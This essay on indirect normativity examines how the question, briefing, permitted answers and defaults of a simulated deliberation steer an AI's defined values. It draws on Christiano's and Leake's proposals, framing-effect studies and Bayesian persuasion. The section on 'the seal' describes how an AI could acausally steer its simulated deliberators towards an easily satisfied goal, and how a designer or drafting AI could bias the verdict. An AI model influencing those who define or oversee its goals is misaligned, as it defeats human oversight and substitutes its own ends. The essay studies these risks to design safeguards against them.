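# How the question and the starting information steer a simulated deliberation that defines an AI's values

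## What is a value-defining deliberation, and who writes its opening materials?

Indirect normativity is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of giving an artificial intelligence goals that people would want it to have. The designer describes a procedure for finding the goal instead of writing the goal down, and the AI's task is to pursue whatever that procedure would yield. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the EA Forum's short reference entry *Indirect normativity*, the standard example of such a procedure is to ask what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an early version called coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligent AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, reasoned better, had more time to think and had matured together as a society.

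A value-defining deliberation is a hypothetical or simulated process of human reflection whose conclusion, called the verdict, is by definition what an AI should pursue. In it, a person or group considers a question at great length. Several proposals tie an AI's goal to a specific deliberation of this kind because nobody has a complete and correct list of human values, and a powerful AI working from a faulty list would act on its faults too. People with enough time and information might find those faults.

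When an AI takes its goal from a value-defining deliberation, its goal is by definition whatever the deliberators would conclude. A jury can convict an innocent person, because whether the defendant committed the crime doesn't depend on the jury. The AI has no comparable independent fact to check the deliberators' conclusion against. If they would conclude that it should fill the oceans with concrete, that is its goal, even if they reasoned badly.

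Before a simulated deliberation starts, whoever designs the AI's goal has to prepare its opening materials. The designer writes the question the deliberators will consider and the briefing they will read, and decides what they know at the outset, which answers count, and what happens if they never answer. The issue is how much power over the verdict this gives the designer.

*On the limits of idealized values* discusses a related philosophical view about value itself, called idealizing subjectivism. On this view, something is intrinsically valuable, relative to a person, if and only if (and because) that person would have certain attitudes towards it in idealized circumstances. One complaint in the essay is that a person can imagine many hypothetical selves and many processes of reflection, and can choose how much authority to give each. An AI of the kind described here can't make that choice,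 because its designer has already picked one process, with one set of opening materials, and given it full authority.

### Two proposals, step by step

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the first precise specification in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). As far as he knew, it was the first exact statement of a goal that an AI could pursue without caveats and without an obviously terrible result. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

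The construction begins with H, a mathematical model of one particular person. The designer gathers data about that person's brain and defines H as the model that a brute-force search would select to explain the data. Nobody has to run the search, because the definition only has to single out one model, just as "the billionth prime" singles out a number that the speaker may not know.

Next comes a hypothetical environment, T, in which H works at an idealized computer with unlimited time and memory. T is easy to define exactly, using either the textbook definition of a Turing machine or a formal specification of the programming language Python without memory limits. H decides what to do there. Christiano expected H to first make a pleasant place to work and then find company by creating emulations (running computer models) of H or of other people, perhaps recovered from simulations of worlds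 like Earth. This community would then work out what should be done, taking as long as it needed.

The process ends by outputting a number. Instead of writing a statement of values, the people inside can set up a calculation whose result depends on what the AI does in the real world, and the AI's goal is to make that result as high as possible. The AI never runs the deliberation. It reasons about the likely output, as its designers can, and even a rough understanding of how people think should lead it to expect that they would score torture badly. Because the AI acts on its prediction of the output, changing the opening materials can change its behaviour even though the deliberation never takes place.

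The proposal also has to cover the case where H hangs the terminal by starting a program that never finishes. A time limit would catch most such accidents, and Christiano was willing to stop ordinary programs after, say, a million years. But he wanted H to be able to run calculations of any length eventually, so a time limit cannot prevent every hang. The designer must therefore decide what number to use if the process never produces one.

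In *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on Arbital from his blog on AI control, Christiano defined the utility U(w) of a possible world w as how good he would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection. He then changed the question the deliberators answer, defining U′(a) as how good he would judge the *action* a to be after the same kind of process. He made the change because an AI guided by U needs a rule for getting from actions to the worlds they might lead to, and philosophers dispute what the right rule is. With U′, the deliberators can settle that for themselves. He also suspected that actions were easier to judge, since evaluating whole worlds might require people to think so long that they became very different from what they are now.

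The substitution is sensible, and it is a good example of what an author of opening materials does. The same person could give conflicting answers to the two questions. They might judge that a world with fewer and happier people would be better than the present one, but that almost every action that would bring it about would be wrong. An AI built on the first answer would then behave differently from an AI built on the second, although both would follow the same person's reflective judgment.

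Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), starts with a real person at a computer. A fixed routine sends this user a large file of random data, which Leake calls the question. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back another file, the answer. The AI does nothing else until the answer arrives. Then the rest of its program starts, with a goal that refers to what this user would have answered if the file had contained a different text. The random file marks the point in history where the definition can substitute any question of the right length.

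A day is little time to develop a theory of human values, so Leake links imaginary days into a chain. The first inserted file contains a request for a utility function that represents human values. Each later file contains the previous answer and a request to improve it. The chain stops when an answer begins with an agreed phrase signalling that the work is done, followed by a piece of formal mathematics. The imaginary users may also ask for a different arrangement, such as fifty parallel chains that each start from a different prompt, and one more chain to combine the results.

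Leake and Persson, at the alignment group Orthogonal, expressed this mathematically. To locate the slot in the physical world, their definition considers pairs of programs. One program reads the file out of a complete description of the world, and the other writes another file of the same length back in. The definition gives more weight to pairs that are simple and quick to run, and to altered worlds that share more of their past with the real one. A cryptographic signature, computed from the answer and the inserted question together, identifies the answer in the altered world's future. The answer's text is then evaluated as mathematics, and it counts only if it yields a function that gives every action open to the AI a score between 0 and 1. The AI tries to find an action with a high score.

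That last condition also discards answers that object to the request. Suppose that 95 percent of the weight falls on answers in which the user explains, in plain English, that the request is a mistake, and 5 percent on one valid scoring function. The procedure drops the English explanations and rescales what remains, so the scoring function ends up with all the weight. Leake and Persson rescale to avoid penalizing a correct guess about where the question sits merely because its answer is harder to find, but the dissenting users still lose their weight. If no valid function turns up anywhere, the simplest of their rules for combining scores gives every action a zero, and what the AI does next depends on how it was programmed to break ties.

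### The seal

If an AI's goal depends on the conclusions of simulated people, and the AI can influence those people, it can lead them to a conclusion that is easy to satisfy. When people discussed Christiano's proposal online in 2012, one reader argued that this danger exists even if the AI cannot communicate with the simulated people. They have unlimited computing power and may well predict what the AI will do. If their output depends on that prediction, the AI can choose its actions for the effect the prediction will have on them. This is usually called acausal control, because no signal passes from the AI to the people. The reader thought it was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

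Another participant answered that the outer AI has no such control over an inner program that takes no input from it. Safety researchers had long discussed putting an AI in a box so that it could not act on the world. Here the deliberation is in the box instead, and the AI is shut out. The inner program should produce its result without any input. The participant later explained that the AI's whole job is to raise the *value* of U, but it should not influence the work of the people who decide what U measures. The seal is the rule that the deliberation takes no input from the AI that will optimize its verdict.

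A designer can leave out the input channel to the deliberation, but cannot stop people with unlimited computers from thinking about the AI outside. Christiano expected them to do so, and thought they might simulate the AI, or watch it reason about them, when deciding how to reward it. A reader of the exchange concluded that the separation between the deliberation and the AI was a safety heuristic, which the deliberators might relax once they knew enough to do so safely. Much of the separation in QACI comes from timing. The user's real day is over before the AI begins to pursue anything, so the AI cannot change the person its goal refers to. Leake made an exception for unusual acausal effects.

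All of this concerns what comes from the AI, but the designer's own text enters separately. In QACI, that text is a constant in the formula, written q′₀, which is the first question the imaginary user receives. Leake and Persson give the example "return a good scoring of actions", encoded as ordinary text and padded with zeros to the length of the real file. That sentence is part of the definition of the AI's goal. Replacing "good" with "fair" or "cautious" would define a different goal, and possibly lead to a different verdict, without breaching the seal. The original wording also involves choices. It covers actions rather than worlds, calls for scores rather than a list of prohibitions, and does not specify for whom the scoring should be good.

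Sealing the deliberation may even increase the designer's influence. In ordinary life, somebody can respond to a slanted question by asking a better one, or a newspaper can report a fact that the briefing omitted. Sealed deliberators can think of other questions themselves, and with enough computing power they can discover a great deal, but apart from their own memories, the opening materials may be the only information they ever get from outside. The seal also doesn't prevent an AI from influencing the deliberation if the designer asks it to draft the briefing, because the drafting happens before the deliberation is sealed.

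### The five parts of the opening materials

In a hypothetical case, a company wants its AI to give the right weight to the interests of people who are not yet born. It defines that weight as whatever at least nine of twelve simulated adults would agree on after deliberating for a thousand years of subjective time. Two employees each draft a set of opening materials.

| Part | First draft | Rival draft |
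|---|---|---|
| Question | What do we owe to people who are not yet born? | How much should living people give up for people who may never exist? |
| Briefing | Forty pages of forecasts on climate, resources and population | The same forty pages, and ten more on poverty today |
| Initial knowledge | The twelve remember their lives up to January 2026 and know that they are simulations | They have the same memories and believe that they are at a long retreat |
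| Permitted answers | Any number from 0 (no weight) to 1 (the same weight as a living person) | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Default outcome | Without nine votes, the weight is 1 | Without nine votes, the weight is 0 |

Neither employee lies in the first two rows, and a reader who saw only one draft might find nothing odd about it. In the row on initial knowledge, however, the rival draft depends on a deception. Telling the twelve the truth about their situation can also affect their answers. In the 2012 discussion, Christiano remarked that a person who discovered that they were in a hypothetical situation would probably change their mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. Somebody else worried that simulated people might decide that their true values were selfish and direct the AI to serve them instead of the biological population. Another objection was that a man locked in a box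 for life with one moral question might grow resentful and give the wrong answer out of spite.

In both drafts, the permitted answers exclude the view that future people count for more than living ones because there may be so many of them. They also exclude the view that a person's weight should depend on whether that person will exist regardless of what the AI does. Four of the twelve deliberators can bring about the default outcome by refusing to agree, which gives an advantage to one side in the first draft and to the opposing side in the second.

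A designer could write perfectly fair materials and still get the verdict he wanted by choosing the twelve participants for their opinions.

### Sensitivity and steerability

To ask how much the choice between two drafts matters, one needs a measure. Let a and b be two sets of opening materials, and let P(v|a) be the probability that the deliberation reaches verdict v when it starts from a. The sensitivity of the deliberation to the difference between a and b is

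S(a, b) = ½ Σᵥ |P(v|a) − P(v|b)|

where the sum runs over all possible verdicts. Statisticians know the quantity as total variation distance. It is 0 when the two drafts give every verdict the same probability, and 1 when no verdict that is possible under one draft is possible under the other.

Suppose that only two verdicts matter in the company's case: a weight of at least one half, and a weight below one half. The higher weight has a probability of 60 percent under the first draft and 40 percent under the rival draft, so the lower weight has 40 percent and 60 percent. Each verdict's probability differs by 0.2 between the drafts, and the sensitivity is half the sum of these differences, which is also 0.2. We halve the sum because probability that moves from one verdict to the other is counted twice. A sensitivity of 0.2 means that the choice of draft can change the probability of any verdict,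 or group of verdicts, by at most 20 percentage points.

The sensitivity does not measure how far apart the verdicts are, so a shift from a weight of 0.50 to 0.51 counts as much as a shift from 0 to 1. If every difference in a conclusion's text made it a new verdict, almost any change of wording would produce a sensitivity close to 1, so it makes sense to group verdicts by what they would have the AI do. A simulation that runs by fixed rules from a fixed start reaches one verdict with certainty, and its sensitivity to a given change is either 0 or 1. Sensitivities between 0 and 1 arise when the choice of persons or random numbers is still open, or when someone has to estimate the result without being able to run the simulation.

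Sensitivity compares two drafts. Steerability concerns a writer with a favourite verdict and a range of drafts to choose from:

steerability towards v = max P(v|a) over all admissible a, minus P(v|a₀)

Here a₀ is a stated baseline, and a draft is admissible if the project's rules allow it. The rules might require that every statement be true, or that a review board approve the draft. Suppose there are only three admissible drafts, and the third, plainer one gives the higher weight a probability of 50 percent. Steerability towards the higher weight is then 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 with the plain draft as baseline, and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 with the rival draft as baseline. The writer has the same options in both calculations, so a steerability figure means little without its baseline.

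Steerability towards a verdict can never exceed the largest sensitivity between the baseline and some admissible draft, but it can be far smaller. For example, with a hundred possible verdicts, the baseline might spread its probability evenly over fifty of them, and the only other admissible draft might spread it evenly over the other fifty. The sensitivity is then 1, the maximum, because the two drafts have no possible verdicts in common. By switching drafts, the writer can guarantee a verdict that the baseline would never produce, but has little control over which one. No verdict has more than a 2 percent chance under either draft, so steerability towards any one of them is at most 0.02.

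### Influence and control

The formula for steerability assumes that the writer picks the best draft for her purpose, but real writers have to guess which one that is. In the earlier example, an employee who wants the higher weight has to choose between two drafts that give it probabilities of 40 and 60 percent. If she tosses a coin, the higher weight comes out half the time. If she guesses right three times in four, it comes out 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 55 percent of the time. If she always guesses right, it comes out 60 percent of the time. The sensitivity is 0.2 in all three cases.

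A writer has influence if her choice among drafts changes the probabilities of the verdicts. She has control only if she can also foresee that change well enough to use it. A writer who lacks this foresight can have influence without control, and may not know that she has any influence.

One commenter in the 2012 discussion suggested that Christiano's process could behave chaotically, because the first person has to build an environment from nothing and each early decision affects later ones. A stray adjective in the question might then change the verdict, and nobody could predict how, so the writer would have influence without control. (Over a long enough deliberation, the effect of the opening might instead fade, leaving the writer little influence either.) If the writer does have control, the AI may end up with the writer's values under the name of everyone's considered judgment. The objection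 to influence alone is that the resulting values are partly an accident of drafting and belong to nobody in particular.

The most direct way for a writer to predict the deliberation's verdict is trial and error. A writer who can easily run the deliberation can try a thousand drafts and submit the one whose verdict they like best, without knowing why it works. Christiano's deliberation, with its unlimited computer, is far too large to run, so its writer would have to rely on smaller trials, a capable AI's predictions, or what is known about how people respond to the way a question is presented.

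## How far does wording move one person's judgment, and does reflection undo it?

The simplest change a writer can make to the opening materials is to describe the same facts in different words, which psychologists call equivalence framing. They have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly with versions of one problem about an epidemic, and their results suggest how wording affects people who read a question and answer it alone.

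### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people if nothing was done. The students chose between two programs and were told to treat the scientific estimates as exact. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another of 155 read them described as deaths.

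| | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Certain program | "200 people will be saved" (72% chose it) | "400 people will die" (22%) |
| Risky program | A 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody (28%) | A 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 die (78%) |

Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so both groups chose between the same two programs. Yet the share choosing the certain program was 50 percentage points lower under the loss wording. If one of these students, picked at random, had decided alone, the sensitivity to the change in wording would have been 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

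The direction of the shift is also predictable. People are more willing to gamble when the outcomes are described as deaths, so a writer who has read the study and wants them to choose the risky program can use that wording to make that choice more likely.

### Later estimates

The original effect was unusually large. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), part of the Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the problem with 6,271 people in 36 samples and found an effect about half as big. It was statistically significant in the original direction in 86 percent of the samples, and it varied between samples no more than chance would explain. The effect did not differ detectably between people who took part online and in a laboratory, or between people in the United States and elsewhere.

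*A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) collects several other estimates. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis pooled more than 100 framing studies with about 30,000 participants. Steiger and Kühberger extended it in 2018 and tried to correct for publication bias, which arises when studies that find no effect stay unpublished. In a 1999 analysis of experiments close to the disease problem, 63 percent chose the certain option under the gain wording and 41 percent under the loss wording, a gap of 22 points. DeKay and colleagues (2022) varied the numbers, the probabilities and what was at stake (human lives, animals, money or crops), and the gap still averaged about 26 points.

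Another meta-analysis, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), covers only moral questions. It combined 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 participants. Each experiment described the same moral problem in both positive and negative terms.

These studies mostly report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. For a choice between two options, a given d corresponds to a gap between the groups of roughly 100 × d/√(d² + 4) percentage points, if the share choosing a given option is about as far above 50% in one group as it is below 50% in the other.

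| Estimate | d | Approximate gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1981 | 1.13 | 49 |
| Kühberger's meta-analysis, 1998 | 0.31 | 15 |
| Steiger and Kühberger, 2018, corrected for publication bias | 0.52 | 25 |
| Klein and colleagues (Many Labs), 2014 | 0.60 | 29 |
| McDonald and colleagues, moral questions, uncorrected | 0.50 | 24 |
| McDonald and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | 0.22 | 11 |

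The two corrections for publication bias gave conflicting results. Steiger and Kühberger were surprised to get a higher figure than the uncorrected 1998 analysis. McDonald and colleagues found that small studies with small effects were missing from the literature, and adding 93 hypothetical ones to fill the gap cut their estimate by more than half.

The Many Labs figure doesn't have this problem, because the team reported every sample. It also casts doubt on the lowest estimate in the table, 0.22. Of the 243 effect sizes that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 207 came from the disease problem or a close variant of it. If that problem still produces a d of 0.60 when all results are reported, 0.22 is probably too low for it. The other 36 effect sizes provide little evidence for any estimate about moral questions in general.

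Heilman and Miclea list several experiments that did not find the effect. Peters notes that later studies have not always reproduced the full reversal, in which the majority changes sides. He still regards people's shift towards risk when outcomes are worded as losses as one of the most solid findings in decision research.

Other changes of wording can have much smaller effects. Health campaigners, for instance, can stress either the benefits of having a cancer test or the drawbacks of skipping it. According to Kühberger's review, meta-analyses of such messages find effects of around d = 0.1, or none. But wording can also shift answers to questions that don't involve a gamble. In a 1941 study that Klein and colleagues also repeated, 62 percent of Americans said no when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46 percent said yes when asked whether it should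 forbid them. A designer asking simulated people what an AI may do would also have to choose between "allow" and "forbid".

### An error, or a reasonable inference?

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each additional life makes less difference to them than the one before. In the version they fitted to data in 1992, a gain of x has a value of x to the power 0.88. A one-third chance of saving 600 people is then worth only about 88 percent as much as saving 200 for certain. With losses, the same flattening makes the certain option look worse, because a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is only about 95 percent as bad as 400 certain deaths. These figures leave out the theory's separate adjustment for how people treat probabilities. On this account,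 the wording sets the reference point, so people choose differently even though the outcomes are the same.

Sher and McKenzie (2006) gave a more charitable explanation, which they called information leakage. A writer's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions is evidence, and a sensible reader uses it. People tend to call a glass half full when it was empty before, and to mention a property when there is more of it than they expected. A reader who learns that a program will save 200 people can therefore reasonably infer that 200 is a good result, and perhaps that the writer favours the program.

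David Mandel (2014) doubted that the two descriptions have the same literal meaning. People often use a number to mean "at least". If a program will save at least 200 people, it may save more, which makes it better than the gamble. If at least 400 people will die under the program, more may die, which makes it worse than the gamble. Someone who understood the problem this way would prefer the certain program under the first wording and the risky one under the second, without being inconsistent.

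The original problem leaves room for such guesses because it states only half of the certain outcome. It mentions either the 200 who live or the 400 who die, but gives both possible results of the risky program. Druckman (2001) described the certain option in full, with 200 people saved and 400 dead, and the effect disappeared. Kühberger explains that it also disappears when the option is described as 200 people saved and 400 *not* saved, which gives the full outcome but still speaks only of saving. This is hard to explain only by how people value gains and losses.

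A study of starlings provides evidence in the other direction. Marsh and Kacelnik (2002) trained the birds to expect either one pellet of food or seven, and then offered them a choice between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. The starlings were more willing to gamble when they had learned to expect seven, which made every outcome a disappointment. They could not have been inferring a speaker's opinion, because no one had described the options to them in words. Kühberger concludes that framing effects have no single source, and this seems right. Some of the shift comes from how people value gains and losses, and some from what they take the writer to mean.

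The participants in a value-defining deliberation know, or can easily work out, that somebody wrote their question on purpose. If the wording shifts their answer because of a quirk in how they value gains and losses, they may be able to find the quirk and correct it. But if they infer from the wording what the writer expects, they have made no mistake, and thinking harder may only help them read the hint more accurately. Their verdict then moves towards the writer's opinion, although the point of consulting them was to get their own.

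They could also distrust the hint. A reader who suspects the writer said "saved" to promote a program might discount the word or overcorrect for it. Because the deliberation is sealed, they cannot ask the writer whether 200 means exactly 200.

### Philosophers and a minute's thought

If carelessness caused the effect, people with years of training in careful argument should show less of it. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, have tested this twice. Their 2012 study used pairs of moral dilemmas, including versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle but one other person will die as a result. Some participants saw a pair in one order and some in the reverse, and the order changed philosophers' judgments as much as other people's.

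The order in which philosophers read the cases even affected the general principles they accepted afterwards. One such principle, the doctrine of double effect, holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Among philosophers who first read a case where the death is a side effect, 62 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who first read a case where the death is the means.

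The second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. All of them answered trolley problems, then two problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident. One of these two used the word "saved" and the other used "die". Half of the participants were asked to reflect by thinking of arguments for and against their first reaction and considering how they would respond to other ways of describing the case. They then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

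On the first of the two problems, 79 percent of the philosophers chose the risky program when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32 percent when they were described as people saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 percent. The gap was 47 points for philosophers and 40 for the other academics, a difference that could be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the effect was smaller among philosophers who already knew about framing effects, or among the 13 percent who called themselves experts on them.

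The instruction to reflect did not reduce the effect either, although people did take longer, with the median time on the first problem rising from 45 seconds to 77. In the trolley cases, reflection lowered the share of people who judged the two cases in a pair to be morally equal from 54 percent to 39, but answers depended on the order of the cases as much as before. One effect from 2012 did not replicate, as the order of the dilemmas no longer changed how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect.

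Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used their results to answer Mandel. If the effect came from reading "200" as "at least 200", experts should have shown a smaller effect, because they would presumably know that the numbers in the problem are meant to be exact, but they didn't. The argument has some force, though someone who knows how experimenters intend a sentence may still hear it in the usual way.

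A later experiment, described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, adapted five known biases to moral scenarios. In one, a man on a pier could draw a shark away from five swimmers, but a fisherman was swimming in its new path. The question referred to either people saved or people killed. Philosophers seemed somewhat less susceptible than laypeople to this change of wording, though other biases still affected them.

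Other kinds of ability do not reduce framing effects much. Intelligence analysts showed larger effects than college students in a 2014 study by Reyna and colleagues, and people who are good with numbers differ little from people who are not. Kühberger finds no consistent link between framing effects and a reflective style of thinking.

What people do in the moment seems to matter more. The effect of wording tends to grow under time pressure, and it shrank in experiments that forced participants to deliberate before choosing, such as one by Almashat and colleagues in 2008. This need not contradict the results from the philosophers, because asking people to reflect and making them wait 15 seconds cannot ensure that they consider the other description. An exercise that makes them work through both options may reveal what the wording left out.

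None of these experiments closely resembles the deliberations in the alignment proposals. The philosophers in the reflection group spent about half a minute longer than the others on a hypothetical case with nothing at stake. Christiano's deliberators could take as long as they needed and could recall the history of framing research. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that intelligent, well-trained people start out immune to framing.

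### How many people would have answered differently?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. In reply, Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, tried to work out how often a frame decides what someone believes, which is not the same as the difference between two groups given different frames.

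In one experiment, participants read versions of a story about a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling, with the buyer as a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger came first, 88 percent judged the lie to a friend worse than the lie to a stranger. When the friend came first, 66 percent did. Demaree-Cotton took the 22-point difference as the chance that a random participant would have answered differently in the other order. The average across the published studies was about 20 percent, so roughly 80 percent of judgments would have stayed the same. Demaree-Cotton thought this might well be reliable enough.

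McDonald and colleagues objected that this survey missed many published studies, and that a gap between groups does not give the chance that a frame determines a particular person's judgment. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose that a change of frame moves 30 people in a hundred from yes to no and 10 from no to yes. The gap is 20 points, but 40 people have changed their answer. With 88 and 66 percent, the share who would switch could be anything from 22 to 46 percent. In the original disease problem, it could be anything from 50 to 94 percent. Demaree-Cotton's 80 percent is therefore the most stability that the data allow, and the true figure may be lower. (The disease problem itself is not in that average, because Demaree-Cotton excluded studies that asked people to choose a program without asking for a moral judgment.)

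The gap is the right number for a designer who cares only about the probability of each verdict, because it equals the sensitivity when one randomly chosen person decides between two answers. The number of individual switches matters when the designer has already chosen a specific person, like the H in Christiano's proposal. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that the data do not show whether everyone is vulnerable a fifth of the time or a fifth of people are vulnerable every time. In the second case, a designer could happen to choose someone who is vulnerable every time, even though the average rate is only a fifth.

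Demaree-Cotton also expects weaker effects on moral questions where people hold firm opinions, since most of the experiments use strange dilemmas with no obvious answer. That is plausible but not very reassuring here, because people don't need a long simulated deliberation to settle questions like whether torturing children is wrong. The questions left for a deliberation that defines an AI's values are likely to resemble the dilemmas.

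Framing can also matter when nobody changes sides. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow argues that even if the content of people's intuitions is fairly stable, framing affects how strongly they hold them. In the hypothetical company's first draft, the twelve deliberators can give future people any weight from 0 to 1. If a different description of the same forecasts slightly weakened everyone's concern for them, the agreed weight could fall from 0.8 to 0.6.

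### Seeing both wordings

Experimenters can count switches directly by giving the same person both versions. In McDonald and colleagues' analysis, studies of this kind gave a d of 0.67, which is not comparable with the 0.50 from separate groups because researchers calculate the two differently. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing this way and concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. So people do not automatically make their answers consistent after seeing both descriptions.

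Sometimes describing the same options in a second way makes the better choice clear. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73 percent) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent chose the other two options, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, and so are $10 better in either case. When 86 other people were shown the combined outcomes, all of them chose the better combination.

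No such addition exposes a mistake in the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman compared changes of frame to viewing a mountain range from different places. If two peaks seem to change their relative height as a hiker moves, the hiker knows that one impression must be wrong, because the peaks have a true height. Someone who favours the certain program under one description and the gamble under another also has a reason to reconsider, but has nothing like a true height to check against. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people want their preferences not to depend on the frame but often do not know which preference to give up. The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests that this may be because people have several stable intuitions that contradict one another, and a wording brings out one of them without creating it.

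After answering a problem with one wording, the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study answered a very similar problem with the other wording. Their second choices were closer to an even split than the choices of people who saw that wording first, probably because some of them stuck to the kind of program they had just chosen. For example, someone who had picked the certain program to save 200 people would pick it again when the outcomes were described as deaths. If so, the second wording has less effect because the first still influences the choice, and a designer who includes both descriptions in the briefing still has to decide which one the deliberators read first.

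## How far can a briefing of true statements steer a careful reader?

Even readers unaffected by wording would depend on the briefing for their facts. Its writer decides which questions anyone investigates, and then which facts to include. A project might try to limit this power by requiring every statement to be true. Economists have worked out how much power remains under such a rule when the reader reasons perfectly and knows what the writer wants.

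### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies how one person, Sender, can change what another person, Receiver, does by controlling what she learns. Sender picks an investigation, which can be as revealing or as uninformative as he likes. Receiver sees which investigation he picked and its true result. She revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and then does what seems best to her.

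Their main example is a trial. A prosecutor and a judge agree that there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge minds both kinds of wrong verdict equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent. (At exactly 50 percent, she does what the prosecutor prefers.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness, but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

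Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits them all. If he always finds out the truth, she convicts 30. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the evidence points to guilt, the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the judge convicts. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

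Her suspicion doesn't protect her, because she has already taken it into account and convicting is still a reasonable response to the report. The investigation doesn't make her decisions more accurate either. She would have been right in 70 of 100 cases by acquitting everybody, and she is still right in 70, with 30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals.

### The bound

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let p be the reader's probability for some claim before she reads the briefing, t the probability at which she will act on it, and q the chance that the briefing brings her to t or higher. The beliefs she might hold afterwards must average out to p. If she expected the briefing to make her more confident on average, she should be more confident already. The cases in which she reaches t contribute at least q × t to that average, and the other cases cannot contribute less than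 zero. So

p ≥ q × t, and therefore q ≤ p/t

with a maximum of 1, since q is a probability. The prosecutor reaches this limit, 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, because he wastes no evidence. When the judge convicts she is exactly at her threshold, and when she acquits she is certain of innocence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that some investigation can produce any set of beliefs with the right average, so in their model a writer can always reach the bound.

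| Probability before reading | Acts at 0.5 | Acts at 0.75 | Acts at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The first column gives the probability that the reader would act if the briefing revealed the whole truth. For the prosecutor, steerability towards conviction is 0.3 measured against full disclosure and 0.6 measured against an empty report. If the judge required 90 percent certainty, he could gain only 3 points over full disclosure. But a high threshold does not protect against a writer on the other side, because the defence can reveal nothing, which leaves the judge at 30 percent, and she never convicts.

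The permitted answers matter too, because the prosecutor benefits from the judge's decision changing at a single point. Suppose a deliberator in the hypothetical company's case thinks the right weight for future people is either 0 or 1, with a 20 percent chance that it is 1. She answers with the permitted number closest to her current probability. If she may give any number from 0 to 1, her answer will average 0.2 whatever the briefing contains. If she may answer only 0, 0.5 or 1, as in the rival draft, she switches from 0 to 0.5 once her probability reaches 25 percent. A briefing can bring her to that point four times in five and convince her the rest of the time that the weight is 0, which raises her average answer to 0.4. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the gain from persuasion may become tiny as the number of options grows. But a writer who cares only whether the weight reaches one half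 can gain even when the deliberator may give any number.

### A moral view on trial

Suppose a deliberator thinks it 30 percent likely that future people matter as much as living ones, and will adopt this view if her estimate reaches 50 percent. The briefing's writer wants her to adopt it and can commission a search for objections. Assume that if the view is right, it has no decisive objection, and if it is wrong, it has one that a long enough search would find.

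The writer commissions a short search, which would find the objection to a wrong view only four times in seven, and honestly reports how long the search lasted and what it found. There is a 60 percent chance that the search finds nothing, in which case the deliberator's probability that the view is right rises to exactly 50 percent and she adopts it. If the view is wrong, she therefore adopts it three times in seven, whereas she never would after a long search.

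This calculation depends on her knowing how short the search was. If the briefing mentions only that a search found no decisive objection, and she assumes the search was thorough, the writer can commission a five-minute search and truthfully report the result, and he will get the verdict he wants almost every time. A rule against false statements therefore doesn't guarantee the bound unless the briefing also explains how the writer gathered the evidence.

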